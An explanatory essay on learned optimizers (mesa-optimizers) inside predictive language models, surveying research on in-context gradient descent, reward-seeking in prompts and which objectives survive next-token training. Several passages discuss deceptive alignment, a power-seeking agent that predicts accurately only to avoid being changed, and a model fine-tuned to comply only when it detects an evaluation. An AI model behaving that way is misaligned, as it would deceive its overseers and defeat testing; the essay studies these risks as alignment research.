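# Which objectives an optimizer learned inside a predictive model would pursue

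## What is a learned optimizer, and what counts as its objective?

A learned optimizer is a process inside a trained machine-learning model that searches through possible outputs for ones that score well on some objective. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model does well at a task. If searching helps with the task, training can produce a model that searches. The AI safety literature also calls such a process, or the model that runs it, a mesa-optimizer. Programmers don't write the search or choose its objective, so that objective can differ from the one used to train the model.

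Researchers first developed these ideas mainly for agents, which act in an environment and collect rewards. The ideas apply less obviously to a pretrained language model, which has been trained only to predict text. If such a model did contain an optimizer, it is not clear what objective the optimizer would pursue.

### How a language model learns to predict

Developers start with an enormous fixed collection of text, much of it scraped from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next at every position in this text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

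The text then reveals its next word, and the model pays a penalty, the next-token loss:

$$L_t = -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Here the next word is "all", which the model gave probability 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. If the model had given "all" probability 1, the loss would have been zero.

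This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a model does worse by putting all its probability on the most likely word. Suppose that in texts like this one "all" follows 70% of the time and "the" 30%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. The average is 0.76 for an overconfident model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for one that assigns 0.5 to each.

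Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the average loss over a batch of text, then moves all the parameters a small step that way. Repeating this with new batches produces a base model. Companies usually train a base model further before selling it as an assistant, first on examples of instructions followed well and then on people's preferences between answers.

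During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities for the next word. Whatever it predicted, the training procedure then supplies the true word and moves to the next position. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes this method, called teacher forcing, as the implicit standard for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. During generation, the model instead picks a token, adds it to the context and predicts again from there, so its earlier outputs become its later inputs. In pretraining, a bad prediction adds to the loss at that position but doesn't change the text that follows.

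### Optimized for something, or optimizing for something

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for. Training a base model to minimize next-token loss therefore does not establish that low loss is the model's own objective. The paper uses a bottle cap as an example. Someone searched through possible designs and chose one that keeps water in, so the cap has a purpose, but it does no searching of its own and has no goal.

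Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally over candidates (outputs, plans, strategies) and picks those that do well by an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss. Most image classifiers, in their view, do not. When gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call gradient descent the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which for a base model is low next-token loss. They call the network the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is their Greek-derived opposite of "meta"), and the mesa-objective is the criterion its internal search uses to score candidates.

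Evolution is their best-known illustration. Roughly speaking, it selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants respond with fixed heuristics. Humans plan, but few people plan to maximize the frequency of their genes, and some decide to have no children. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander extends the comparison to language models. Evolution shaped every human faculty through reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum rather than about reproducing. Similarly, he argues, pressure to predict tokens can build machinery whose workings have nothing to do with asking what the next token will be.

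The analogy with evolution shows that a model trained to predict doesn't necessarily aim to predict. It doesn't establish what the model aims at instead, or whether it aims at anything, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves offer evolution only as an evocative comparison.

A mismatch between the learned objective and the base objective can go unnoticed because training checks only the cases it contains. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent pursuing the second objective would go to the red objects instead of the doors. "Reach something red" is a proxy objective, meaning one that differs from the base objective but correlates with it throughout training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends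 the worry to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, explicitly including next-word predictors.

### The argument over the word "optimizer"

The definition above is narrow and concerns a system's internal workings. Many people use the word more loosely, for anything that behaves as though it had a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a respectable version of this looser usage, in which we treat a thing as having goals when doing so helps to predict it.

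Hubinger defended the narrow version on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. Its host, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition should be easier to work with, because gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and researchers know far more about what networks do than about how they do it. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that behaviour in training cannot show which objective a model has learned. If a model is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit, seeking the exit and seeking the arrow produce the same behaviour. The difference would show only in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Which objective the model learns therefore depends on the training process's biases, for instance towards simpler solutions, and those biases act on internal structure.

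This seems right for prediction. Anyone who wants to predict which objective training will produce has to compare candidate mechanisms, because the candidates behave alike. But the narrow definition is awkward as a test to run on a real network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues concede in a companion post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to say whether a given model is one.

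Researchers disagree about whether even some simple programs are optimizers. One example is a program that fits a line to points by repeatedly reducing the squared error, with the formula for that error fixed in its code. Some researchers deny that it optimizes anything, because the same code can't be given a different objective. They note that for any program, one can write down a function that peaks exactly at the program's output, so if that were enough, every program would be an optimizer and the word would not be much use. Others reply that minimizing a fixed loss is the textbook case of optimization. The requirement that the objective be replaceable is also vague, because it is unclear how much of a program one may change before it becomes a different program.

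A second objection is that the line-fitter ranks candidates only by how well they match some data, not by how its output would affect the world. Most of the alarm about learned optimizers concerns systems that do take those effects into account, so some would call only those systems optimizers. That seems too strict, since it would exclude gradient descent. It is cleaner to count the line-fitter as an optimizer and treat sensitivity to real-world consequences as a feature that an objective may or may not have.

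The choice of definition affects what we can discover about a base model's objective. Under a loose definition, the objective is a good summary of the model's behaviour, and the training procedure nearly gives us one, which is that the model continues text as the text's source would have. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system appears to pursue its behavioural objective, and they note that even a brick arguably has one, namely behaving like a brick. Under a narrow definition, the objective has to be found in the network's internal mechanism. It might be surprising, or there might be none if the network turns out to be a large bundle of heuristics that does no search.

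### Why a predictor might search at all

Bundles of heuristics are often enough. Hubinger and colleagues point to tic-tac-toe, which a few rules play perfectly. Search starts to pay when situations are so varied that no stock of ready-made answers covers them, and they give a toy model of the trade-off. Let P be the total optimization effort that training can spend, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining options), and let N be the number of situations that each need a different policy. Building a model that can do x bits of its own searching costs training f(x) bits. Whatever is left over goes into tuning and spreads thinly across all N situations, while the model's own search applies in full to whichever situation it faces. The effort that bears on each situation is then

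$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation takes 500 of them. With 10 situations, pure tuning gives 100 bits for each, while building the search and tuning with the rest gives only 60. With 1,000 situations, pure tuning gives 1 bit for each, while building the search gives 10.5. More diverse training data therefore favours search, and few training sets are as diverse as the text of the web.

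Training that favors short descriptions may also produce an optimizer. A general routine for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training may find the routine even if that maze is the only training example.

The argument most relevant to language models is that people wrote the text, and people plan. They write letters to get jobs, argue towards conclusions, and record chess games in which the players searched for each move. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that reasoning about people will therefore involve reasoning about optimization, and that a system with the machinery for this could probably reuse it to do its own optimizing. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a conjecture, and the argument depends heavily on it.

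Other considerations make learned optimizers less likely. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favours working things out during training and storing the results. A network also has to finish its calculation by the time it produces an output, which limits how much it can search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Since then, researchers have reported small learned optimizers inside predictive models.

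### The model and the characters it predicts

If a network has to model how planners plan in order to predict them, it will represent goals of some kind, and it matters whose goals those are.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a base model continuing a short story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants, and Marks and colleagues compare it to an author who must understand the psychology of the characters. They think it is sensible to speak of David's goals but much more doubtful to speak of the model's. Similarly, a model that predicts an ambitious politician's speeches need not be ambitious. The same network will represent the opposite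 ambition when it predicts the rival candidate's speeches, and it needs to represent no ambition at all when it predicts a tide table.

To predict a grandmaster's next move well in a chess transcript, a model might have to search for good moves. That search would have to score positions by how well they suit White when predicting White's moves, and by how well they suit Black when predicting Black's. If the players are beginners, the best prediction may be a blunder. This imagined model does search, and it represents the search's objective, but the text sets that objective and changes it from line to line. Hubinger and colleagues insist that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. On that reading, the chess search is a component, and the interesting question is what, if anything, governs how the model uses it.

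Marks and colleagues describe two opposed views of whether a model has goals of its own. In one, the model is an alien agent, like the "shoggoth" of horror fiction, that plays its characters for its own reasons. In the other, the model is more like an operating system or a simulation engine, which runs characters that pursue goals but pursues none itself. They report that people usually see base models in the second way, and they leave open how far this view holds once further training has turned a model into an assistant. They also compare the model to an actor, who could have Hamlet argue for higher actors' salaries if the actor cared about pay. This suggests that an objective belonging to the model should push many unrelated characters in the same direction, whereas a character's goals should appear where the text calls for that character.

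### Three candidate answers

Suppose a base model contains an optimizer in the narrow sense, and the optimizer's objective belongs to the model and not to some character. There are three broad candidates for that objective.

The mesa-objective could be the same as the base objective, prediction accuracy. The search would then score candidate outputs by how much probability they give to the actual next token. Even then, the model might optimize accuracy on the current token alone or over a longer stretch of tokens.

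The optimizer's objective could be a proxy tied to the data, such as how plausible a continuation looks or how well it continues an existing pattern. This proxy would be like redness in the maze. In ordinary text, plausible continuations are almost always accurate, but the two differ when the true continuation is odd. If a writer habitually misspells a word, an accurate predictor gives the misspelling a high probability, while one that favors well-formed prose gives it a low one. Pretraining would correct that error if the text contained enough such writers, so a proxy that lasts has to differ from accuracy in cases that are rare in training.

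The objective could instead be some outcome in the world outside the text, such as a reader's approval or a larger supply of paperclips. Such an objective has no evident connection to predicting the next word of a fixed document. An optimizer that had it would still need to predict well throughout pretraining. The usual explanation for how it might do so is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training only as a means to a goal it can pursue later.

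## Have optimizers been found inside predictive models, and what did they optimize?

Researchers have found learned optimizers inside predictive models, mainly in small models trained on artificial data. The best-understood of these optimizers minimize a prediction error. Each one works on the model's context, the input it has received so far. Researchers still disagree about whether anything similar happens in large language models trained on natural text.

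### Gradient descent inside a sequence predictor

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict artificial sequences. In the simplest version each token is a list of numbers, and a fixed rule produces each token from the one before:

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t$$

Here W is a matrix, and the sequences also contain random noise. The researchers drew a new W for every sequence, so to do well a model had to work out the rule from the tokens in its context instead of memorizing one rule. This is an example of in-context learning. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next token, the usual substitute for next-token loss when tokens are numbers instead of words.

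A sensible way to find the rule is to look for the matrix Φ that would have made the smallest errors on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert x_{i+1} - \Phi x_i \rVert^2$$

In the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before, so the next is 1. A learner that doesn't know this rule has to estimate the multiplier Φ. If it starts from Φ = 0, it predicts zero every time, so its errors are 4 and 2. The slope of half the summed squared error is then −(4×8 + 2×4) = −40. With a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent moves Φ to 0.4 and the prediction for the next number to 0.8. A second step moves Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96.

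A transformer can do this arithmetic with attention, the operation by which each position in a sequence collects information from earlier positions. If the learner starts from zero and takes one step of size η, its prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_{i+1}\,(x_i \cdot x_t)$$

The layer compares the current token with each earlier one, then adds up the tokens that followed those earlier ones, each weighted by the similarity. In the example, this gives 0.01 × (4×16 + 2×8) = 0.8 again. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified kind that doesn't normalize the weights, can perform exactly this step. They also proved that a deep stack of such layers can get arbitrarily close to the best-fitting matrix.

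The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, but training did find them in the single-layer models. The trained parameters had almost exactly the pattern used in the proof, and the models' error settled at the level of one well-tuned gradient step. In six-layer linear models, the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy.

They then turned to standard transformers, with all the usual components and ordinary one-observation tokens. The first layer learned to copy the previous token into the current one, which gives later layers the input-and-answer pairs they need to fit a rule. With longer contexts, the error of a seven-layer model fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for its own best performance and not to imitate the network. The next token also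 became easier to read off from the network's activations layer by layer, as one would expect if each layer improved a running estimate. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, though, because any two algorithms that get close to the best possible error will produce similar curves.

A further experiment shows that the learned algorithm fitted each token from the one before it, even where this was no longer sensible. After training, the researchers gave the models a different task, a list of inputs and labels (input, label, input, label) with a final input to label. The models improved as the list grew, although they had never trained on such lists. But they did worse than a proper regression because they treated every consecutive pair of tokens as an example of the rule. In a list of n examples, this includes n−1 useless pairs that each join a label to the next, unrelated input.

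### What a proof for one layer needs

Von Oswald and colleagues observed that training finds the gradient step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a single linear attention layer and noiseless sequences that follow x(t+1) = W x(t), where W multiplies each coordinate by its own number of absolute value 1. The proof also assumes that training starts from a particular simple arrangement of the parameters and moves in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, training converges to a layer that takes one gradient step on the squared error over the context, starting from a guess of zero.

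The proof requires the average of some products of the first token's coordinates to be zero in each sequence. These are the products in which some coordinate appears exactly once, such as the first coordinate times the square of the second. Certain higher moments must also be finite. Both conditions hold if the coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments, for example if each is drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve) centered at zero.

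The condition guarantees that the optimizer appears, but not that it works well. With a Gaussian first token and long sequences, the layer's prediction averages only one fifth of the right value, because the layer uses a single step size for every sequence. Errors on sequences with large numbers add most to the squared loss, and a big step would overshoot on those sequences, so training settles on a step of 1/(5σ²), where σ² is the variance of the coordinates. For a coordinate that starts at x, the prediction is then about x²/(5σ²) times the true value, a ratio that averages 1/5. The layer does recover the rule if each sequence starts from a token with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, since one step size then suits all the sequences.

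Zheng and colleagues also examined a case that breaks the condition, in which every sequence starts with a token made entirely of ones. Training then doesn't produce plain gradient descent on the squared error. Their simulations suggest that it produces a preconditioned version, in which a matrix stretches or rotates the step before the layer takes it. The objective is still low squared error on the context. So a small change in the data can alter the algorithm that training produces, even in a minimal transformer. How far the theorem extends to deeper models is an open question.

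### Is error on the context an objective?

The objective of these optimizers resembles the first of the three candidates, prediction accuracy. But the base objective is error on the next token, averaged over all training sequences, while the mesa-objective is error on the tokens already in the current context. The mesa-objective is therefore technically a proxy, and a very good one as long as each sequence follows a single rule. If the rule changed halfway through, the first half of the sequence would still affect the fit and make the next prediction worse.

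The objective also doesn't involve the world outside the sequence. The search scores possible rules against tokens that have already arrived, which no output can change, so the objective doesn't favor one future over another. Unlike planning networks for games, the optimizer doesn't choose moves, and it doesn't plan for later words either.

There is a serious objection to calling squared error the layer's objective. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but the formula for the one-layer prediction contains no squared error. It is a sum of products that equals a gradient step on squared error. Minimizing absolute error would require a different layer, because the gradient would then depend on each error's sign and not its size, and the layer has no setting that makes this change. On this view, the network performs "gradient descent on squared error"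 as a single fixed operation, rather than applying a general gradient descent procedure to squared error.

The earlier argument about the line-fitting program also applies to this real trained network. One possible compromise is to ask for a demonstration that the target can change. For example, a circuit might minimize absolute, squared or worst-case error depending on the prompt, or a researcher might change one internal parameter and see the same circuit optimize for a different target.

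Where a circuit's target comes from matters more here than whether the circuit counts as an optimizer. A fixed least-squares circuit has an objective that is easy to state and can't change unless training changes the circuit's parameters. If a circuit in a predictive model can switch targets, the obvious place for it to get them is the context. The toy models count as optimizers in the sense that they improve a candidate step by step according to a definite score, but they are poor evidence about optimizers whose goals can change, which are the ones people mostly worry about.

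### The dispute over large language models

Large language models also learn from their prompts. Given a few sentences labelled as positive or negative, a model can label a new one without any change to its parameters. Von Oswald's *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* showed that transformers trained directly on regression problems fit models by gradient descent as they process their input. Other researchers proposed that large pretrained models do something similar, in effect fine-tuning themselves temporarily on the examples in the prompt. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes this as a prominent hypothesis, but notes that work on standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs, a form that ordinary prose rarely takes.

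*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) describes a test of the hypothesis that pretrained models learn from examples in their prompts by gradient descent. One copy of a model receives the examples in its prompt, along with a new question. Another copy trains on the same examples by gradient descent, then receives only the question. If the hypothesis is right, the two copies should behave alike. The result depends on the similarity metric and the baseline. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) recounts that a 2024 study found important problems with the metrics and baselines in an influential earlier comparison by Dai and colleagues. Another study that year argued that transformers use higher-order optimization, which takes account of how the slope itself changes, rather than gradient descent.

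*The Alchemy of Thought* reports that in-context learning behaved like both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification on the same examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored examples most similar to the new case and copies their labels, without fitting a rule. Both could match because the one-step formula above already weights each earlier answer by its similarity to the current input. A single gradient step from zero therefore looks a lot like a lookup, and the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour on a few examples.

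Von Oswald and colleagues could distinguish similarity lookup from least-squares fitting in their artificial setting by making each token a longer list of numbers. Similarity lookup gets worse quickly as the lists grow, while least-squares fitting barely suffers if the context grows in proportion. They found that least squares stayed accurate, and that attention in their trained transformers, after the first layer, behaved almost like the linear attention that fitting needs. This test relied on knowing the true rule behind every sequence, which nobody knows for web text.

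*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, still treats the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. It also notes that some of the theoretical constructions aren't guaranteed to reach the best fit when each position can see only earlier tokens, as in a language model, because they then amount to taking one step per new example with a step size that never shrinks. It is therefore plausible but unproven that large language models run gradient descent on natural text, and even if they do, the evidence favours a loose, approximate version of it.

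### Predictors trained on records of learning

Training a model to predict can also produce an optimizer that pursues something other than low prediction error. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict the next action in records of other programs learning by trial and error. They first ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts a program's behaviour to earn more reward, separately on many tasks. They saved each complete history of observations, actions and rewards, from the early, unskilled attempts to the late, skilled ones. Then they trained a single transformer on long stretches of these histories, using a loss that was the equivalent of next-token loss for actions and gave no credit for earning reward.

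One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal square. The program receives its own position as input but can find the goal only by landing on it and receiving a reward. Each attempt starts at the centre and lasts 20 moves. When tested on new goals with its parameters frozen, the transformer explored until it found the reward and returned to it in later attempts, so its score rose as its history accumulated in the context. A harder task, which required finding an invisible key and then an invisible door, had 6,561 possible configurations. The transformer came close to the best possible score even though training had covered fewer than 2,000 of them.

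Two controls show where this ability came from. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of model only on expert behaviour, with no record of the expert getting better, it mostly failed to explore or improve. When they varied the context length, in-context learning began to appear once the context covered about one attempt, and near-optimal learning needed two to four attempts. Behaviour within a single attempt looks like a fixed strategy, so there is improvement to predict only across attempts.

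This transformer can fairly be described as an optimizer that pursues reward, and it does much better on the switching test than the least-squares circuit. With the same frozen parameters, it goes to a different square in each task, because the rewards in its context indicate which square is right. But the reward-seeking belongs first to the learner whose actions the transformer predicts, much as a chess-playing character's wish to win belongs to the character. To predict an improving learner accurately, the transformer has to produce actions that improve.

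Imitation can largely explain some results that seem to go beyond it. The transformer learned new tasks from fewer attempts than the algorithm that had generated its data, but Laskin and colleagues trace much of this advantage to the form of the records. The source algorithms ran many copies of the program in parallel and pooled their experience, so each saved history shows one copy improving faster than its own experience would allow. A model trained to predict these histories will also learn fast. The researchers got a similar speed-up from a single copy by keeping only every tenth attempt. When they started the transformer off with a mediocre player's history, it improved until it was nearly optimal, as the player in the training records would have done.

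These results are consistent with the transformer either seeking reward or predicting learners who seek reward. Given the history of a learner that steadily got worse, a predictor should continue the decline, while a reward-seeker should reverse it. The training records showed learners getting better, so training did not favor either behavior over the other.

### Rewards in the prompts of language models

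Few documents on the web record someone trying a task repeatedly and getting a score after each attempt. So it is an open question whether a language model without special training on such records treats a reward in its prompt as something to maximize. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that it does, and that language models can optimize a reward signal without any change in their parameters. They had language models answer a question, attached a numerical reward to the answer, and put all the earlier answers and rewards into the next prompt. The answers improved as the prompt grew, even when the model itself supplied the rewards.

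*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. It proves that attention can combine earlier attempts, weighted by their rewards, in a way that resembles a standard reinforcement-learning update. As with the first gradient-descent proofs, this shows what attention could do with suitable parameters, and the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

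The improvement might instead come from the earlier answers that appear in the prompt with the rewards, since seeing several attempts at a problem could help however they are scored. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the rewards while keeping the format the same. They used programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests the code passed, and a text-based game of simple science tasks. In one condition the model saw the true rewards. In others they swapped high rewards for low ones, chose the rewards at random, or left them out.

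The model kept improving in all these conditions. Even with the rewards reversed, so that good attempts carried bad scores, it did much better than a model that saw no earlier attempts. A model maximizing the reward should have got worse under reversal. The true rewards helped slightly on the programming problems. This is close to the earlier switching test, and the model's target mostly did not change with the rewards.

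Kwon and colleagues then gave six models identical sets of earlier attempts with different reward labels. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, and the true rewards beat both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of those 147. The effect of reward is probably not as weak as that count suggests. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, the true rewards would score highest by chance in about a third of the 147 cases, or roughly 49. Ties must therefore have been common, perhaps because the model had solved the easier problems under every condition, and a tie counts against the true rewards.

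The measurements of copying are more informative. In one model, 16.3% of answers matched a stored attempt even when the model couldn't see the attempts, because those were answers it tended to give. Showing the attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. Adding rewards shifted the copying towards good attempts and away from bad ones, as expected, but this effect was only about 14% as large as that of showing the attempt. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the copying only from 30.5% to about 27%, and explicitly telling the model to try something different barely changed it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any change in reward did.

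This fits a model that continues the pattern in its context much better than one that searches for reward. The contrast with algorithm distillation also makes sense, since the rewards in Laskin and colleagues' records helped to predict the next action. However, Kwon and colleagues didn't test very large models or models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, and they don't rule out prompts that would make models respond more strongly to reward. They also couldn't tell whether the models failed to understand the rewards or understood them and followed their existing preferences anyway. Some of the six models, such as GPT-5-mini, are assistants that went through further training after pretraining, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

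## Which objectives can survive next-token training?

Next-token training works against an objective to the extent that the objective worsens predictions on the training text. Even a strange objective faces no pressure from the loss if it leaves those predictions unchanged.

### How the loss removes a goal

Consider records of games by a weak chess player. In a certain kind of position, this player blunders with probability 0.6, finds the best move with probability 0.3 and plays something else with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each of these three options as a single token. A model that reports exactly these odds has an average next-token loss of

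$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses the natural logarithm. No other odds do better on average.

Now suppose the model's output comes from a system that tries to win. It finds the best move and puts probability 0.90 on it, with 0.05 on each of the other two options. Its average loss is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.05 + 0.3\ln 0.90 + 0.1\ln 0.05) \approx 2.13$$

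This system would beat the weak player at chess, but it predicts the player's moves worse, by 1.23 nats each time such a position comes up. Gradient descent corrects this. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the average loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability minus its true frequency. The slope is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the best move and 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 for the blunder, so training lowers the best move's score and raises the blunder's. The corrections stop only when the predicted probabilities match the player's true frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

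A goal that affects the output only slightly adds much less loss. If the system shifts just 0.05 of probability from the blunder to the best move, its loss is about 0.904 instead of 0.898. That increase is roughly 1/200 of the extra loss for a system that plays all-out to win. Training still pushes against the bias, but only weakly, and it may achieve little if such positions are rare in the text.

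Training also need not remove the search for good moves. The model should put a probability of 0.3 on the best move, so finding that move helps it predict. A network could keep a component that searches for winning moves and use its output as one input among others, because the loss removes only the component's control over the final probabilities.

### Objectives that make the same predictions

Suppose instead that every record comes from a strong player, who plays the best move 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. The system that tries to win now gives exactly the right odds. Its loss is about 0.39, the lowest possible, and a system that only tries to predict has the same loss. The average correction is zero for both, so no amount of further training on this player's games would distinguish them.

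Games by weak players would separate the two, and the web has plenty of those. But the same problem arises for any two objectives that disagree only in situations the training text doesn't contain. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote the relationship between the objectives as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

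Here θ is the model's parameters and π is its policy, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a base model, the base objective is the negative of the next-token loss. The formula assumes that the learned optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective. Training scores only the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data get the same score.

Training can fail to select the right objective even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer could infer from the delay that the lamp, not the button, determines the reward. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favor either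 one. Similarly, the web contains many papers that explain how developers train language models. A model could learn from them exactly what next-token loss is without making low loss its own objective.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest question-answering system, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose developers train a weather-reporting AI on questions about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, checking its answers against measurements. Someone then asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. One system gives its honest best guess, while another gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. The feedback leaves this ambiguity because both systems could have answered every training question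 correctly.

The true next token is correct feedback in much the same sense, so the result also applies informally to pretraining. But it shows only that training isn't certain to produce the right system, without estimating how often it would produce the wrong one. The proof also covers only training strategies that don't favour any one system among those that are equally capable. Gradient descent may well favour some of them, perhaps those whose objectives are simpler or take less computation.

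Training data can fail to distinguish between two objectives even when both are kinds of prediction. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a question-answering AI trained on historical data, where its answers had no influence on the events they were about. One policy predicts what will really happen, and another predicts what would happen if the AI made no prediction. Both fit the historical data equally well. They would differ if traders trusted the AI's stock market forecasts, because a forecast of rising prices could then make prices rise.

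Testing a finished model runs into the same difficulty. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way, a finite set of tests can't distinguish between hypotheses about the model that all predict the observed results. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly with those prompts but behaved differently when a prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. The experiment shows that such models are possible, but because Santos-Grueiro trained this behaviour in on purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce them.

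Behaviour is still useful evidence, because each new kind of text that the model predicts well rules out objectives that would have led it to predict that text badly. Choosing among the remaining objectives requires looking inside the model or knowing what training favours besides low loss.

### Nine candidate structures

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a pretrained language model might be doing internally. Some involve a "camera", the part of the world whose readings a model tries to predict or affect. For a language model, the natural camera is the whole process that gathers text from the web, filters it and turns it into tokens. The table applies each of the nine to the weak chess player's next move.

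| Structure | How it would handle the weak player's move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that minimizes its next-token loss | Works out which moves the training set probably contains here, then picks the odds with the lowest expected loss | Kept |
| An agent that maximizes long-run accuracy | Picks odds for the sake of total accuracy over many predictions, and might accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier | Kept |
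| A deceptive agent that seeks power | Gives accurate odds because training would change it if it didn't | Kept |
| A general inductor | Considers every computable process that could have produced the record, weights each by how well it has fitted so far, and averages their predictions | Kept |
| A predictive model of the world with fixed, physical cameras | Models the player, the game and the website that stores the record, then gives the odds of what the site shows next | Kept |
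| A loose collection of heuristics | Applies rules of thumb, such as "weak players grab undefended pieces" | Dropped |
| A generative model of token transitions | Relies on which chess symbols usually follow which | Dropped |
| A simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans | Chooses a weak player from its stock and imitates that person | Dropped |
| An agent that optimizes a proxy, such as correct grammar | Favours moves in tidy, standard notation | Dropped |

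Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues drop four of the nine structures because they think those four wouldn't scale. They are interested only in models that do well enough at pretraining to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above, so a dropped structure could still describe a weaker model.

They reject the hypothesis that the model is a loose collection of heuristics because predicting agents such as humans should require some optimization. They also point out that language models contain fairly complex mechanisms, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what followed it. They seem right to rule out a model with no search, but their argument leaves open a network with thousands of heuristics and a few narrow optimizers, like the circuits that fit a rule to the numbers in their context. Such a network does some optimizing but might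 have no overall objective. Someone who favors the heuristics view could accept this version without changing their view much.

The argument for dropping the model of token transitions is that text depends on the world, so good prediction requires a model of the world. This is convincing if "token transitions" means shallow statistics about which symbols tend to follow which. The best move in an unfamiliar chess position, for example, depends on where the pieces stand, and the last few symbols don't reveal that. But if the phrase covers any way of computing next-token probabilities, it describes every structure in the table, so there is no separate candidate to eliminate.

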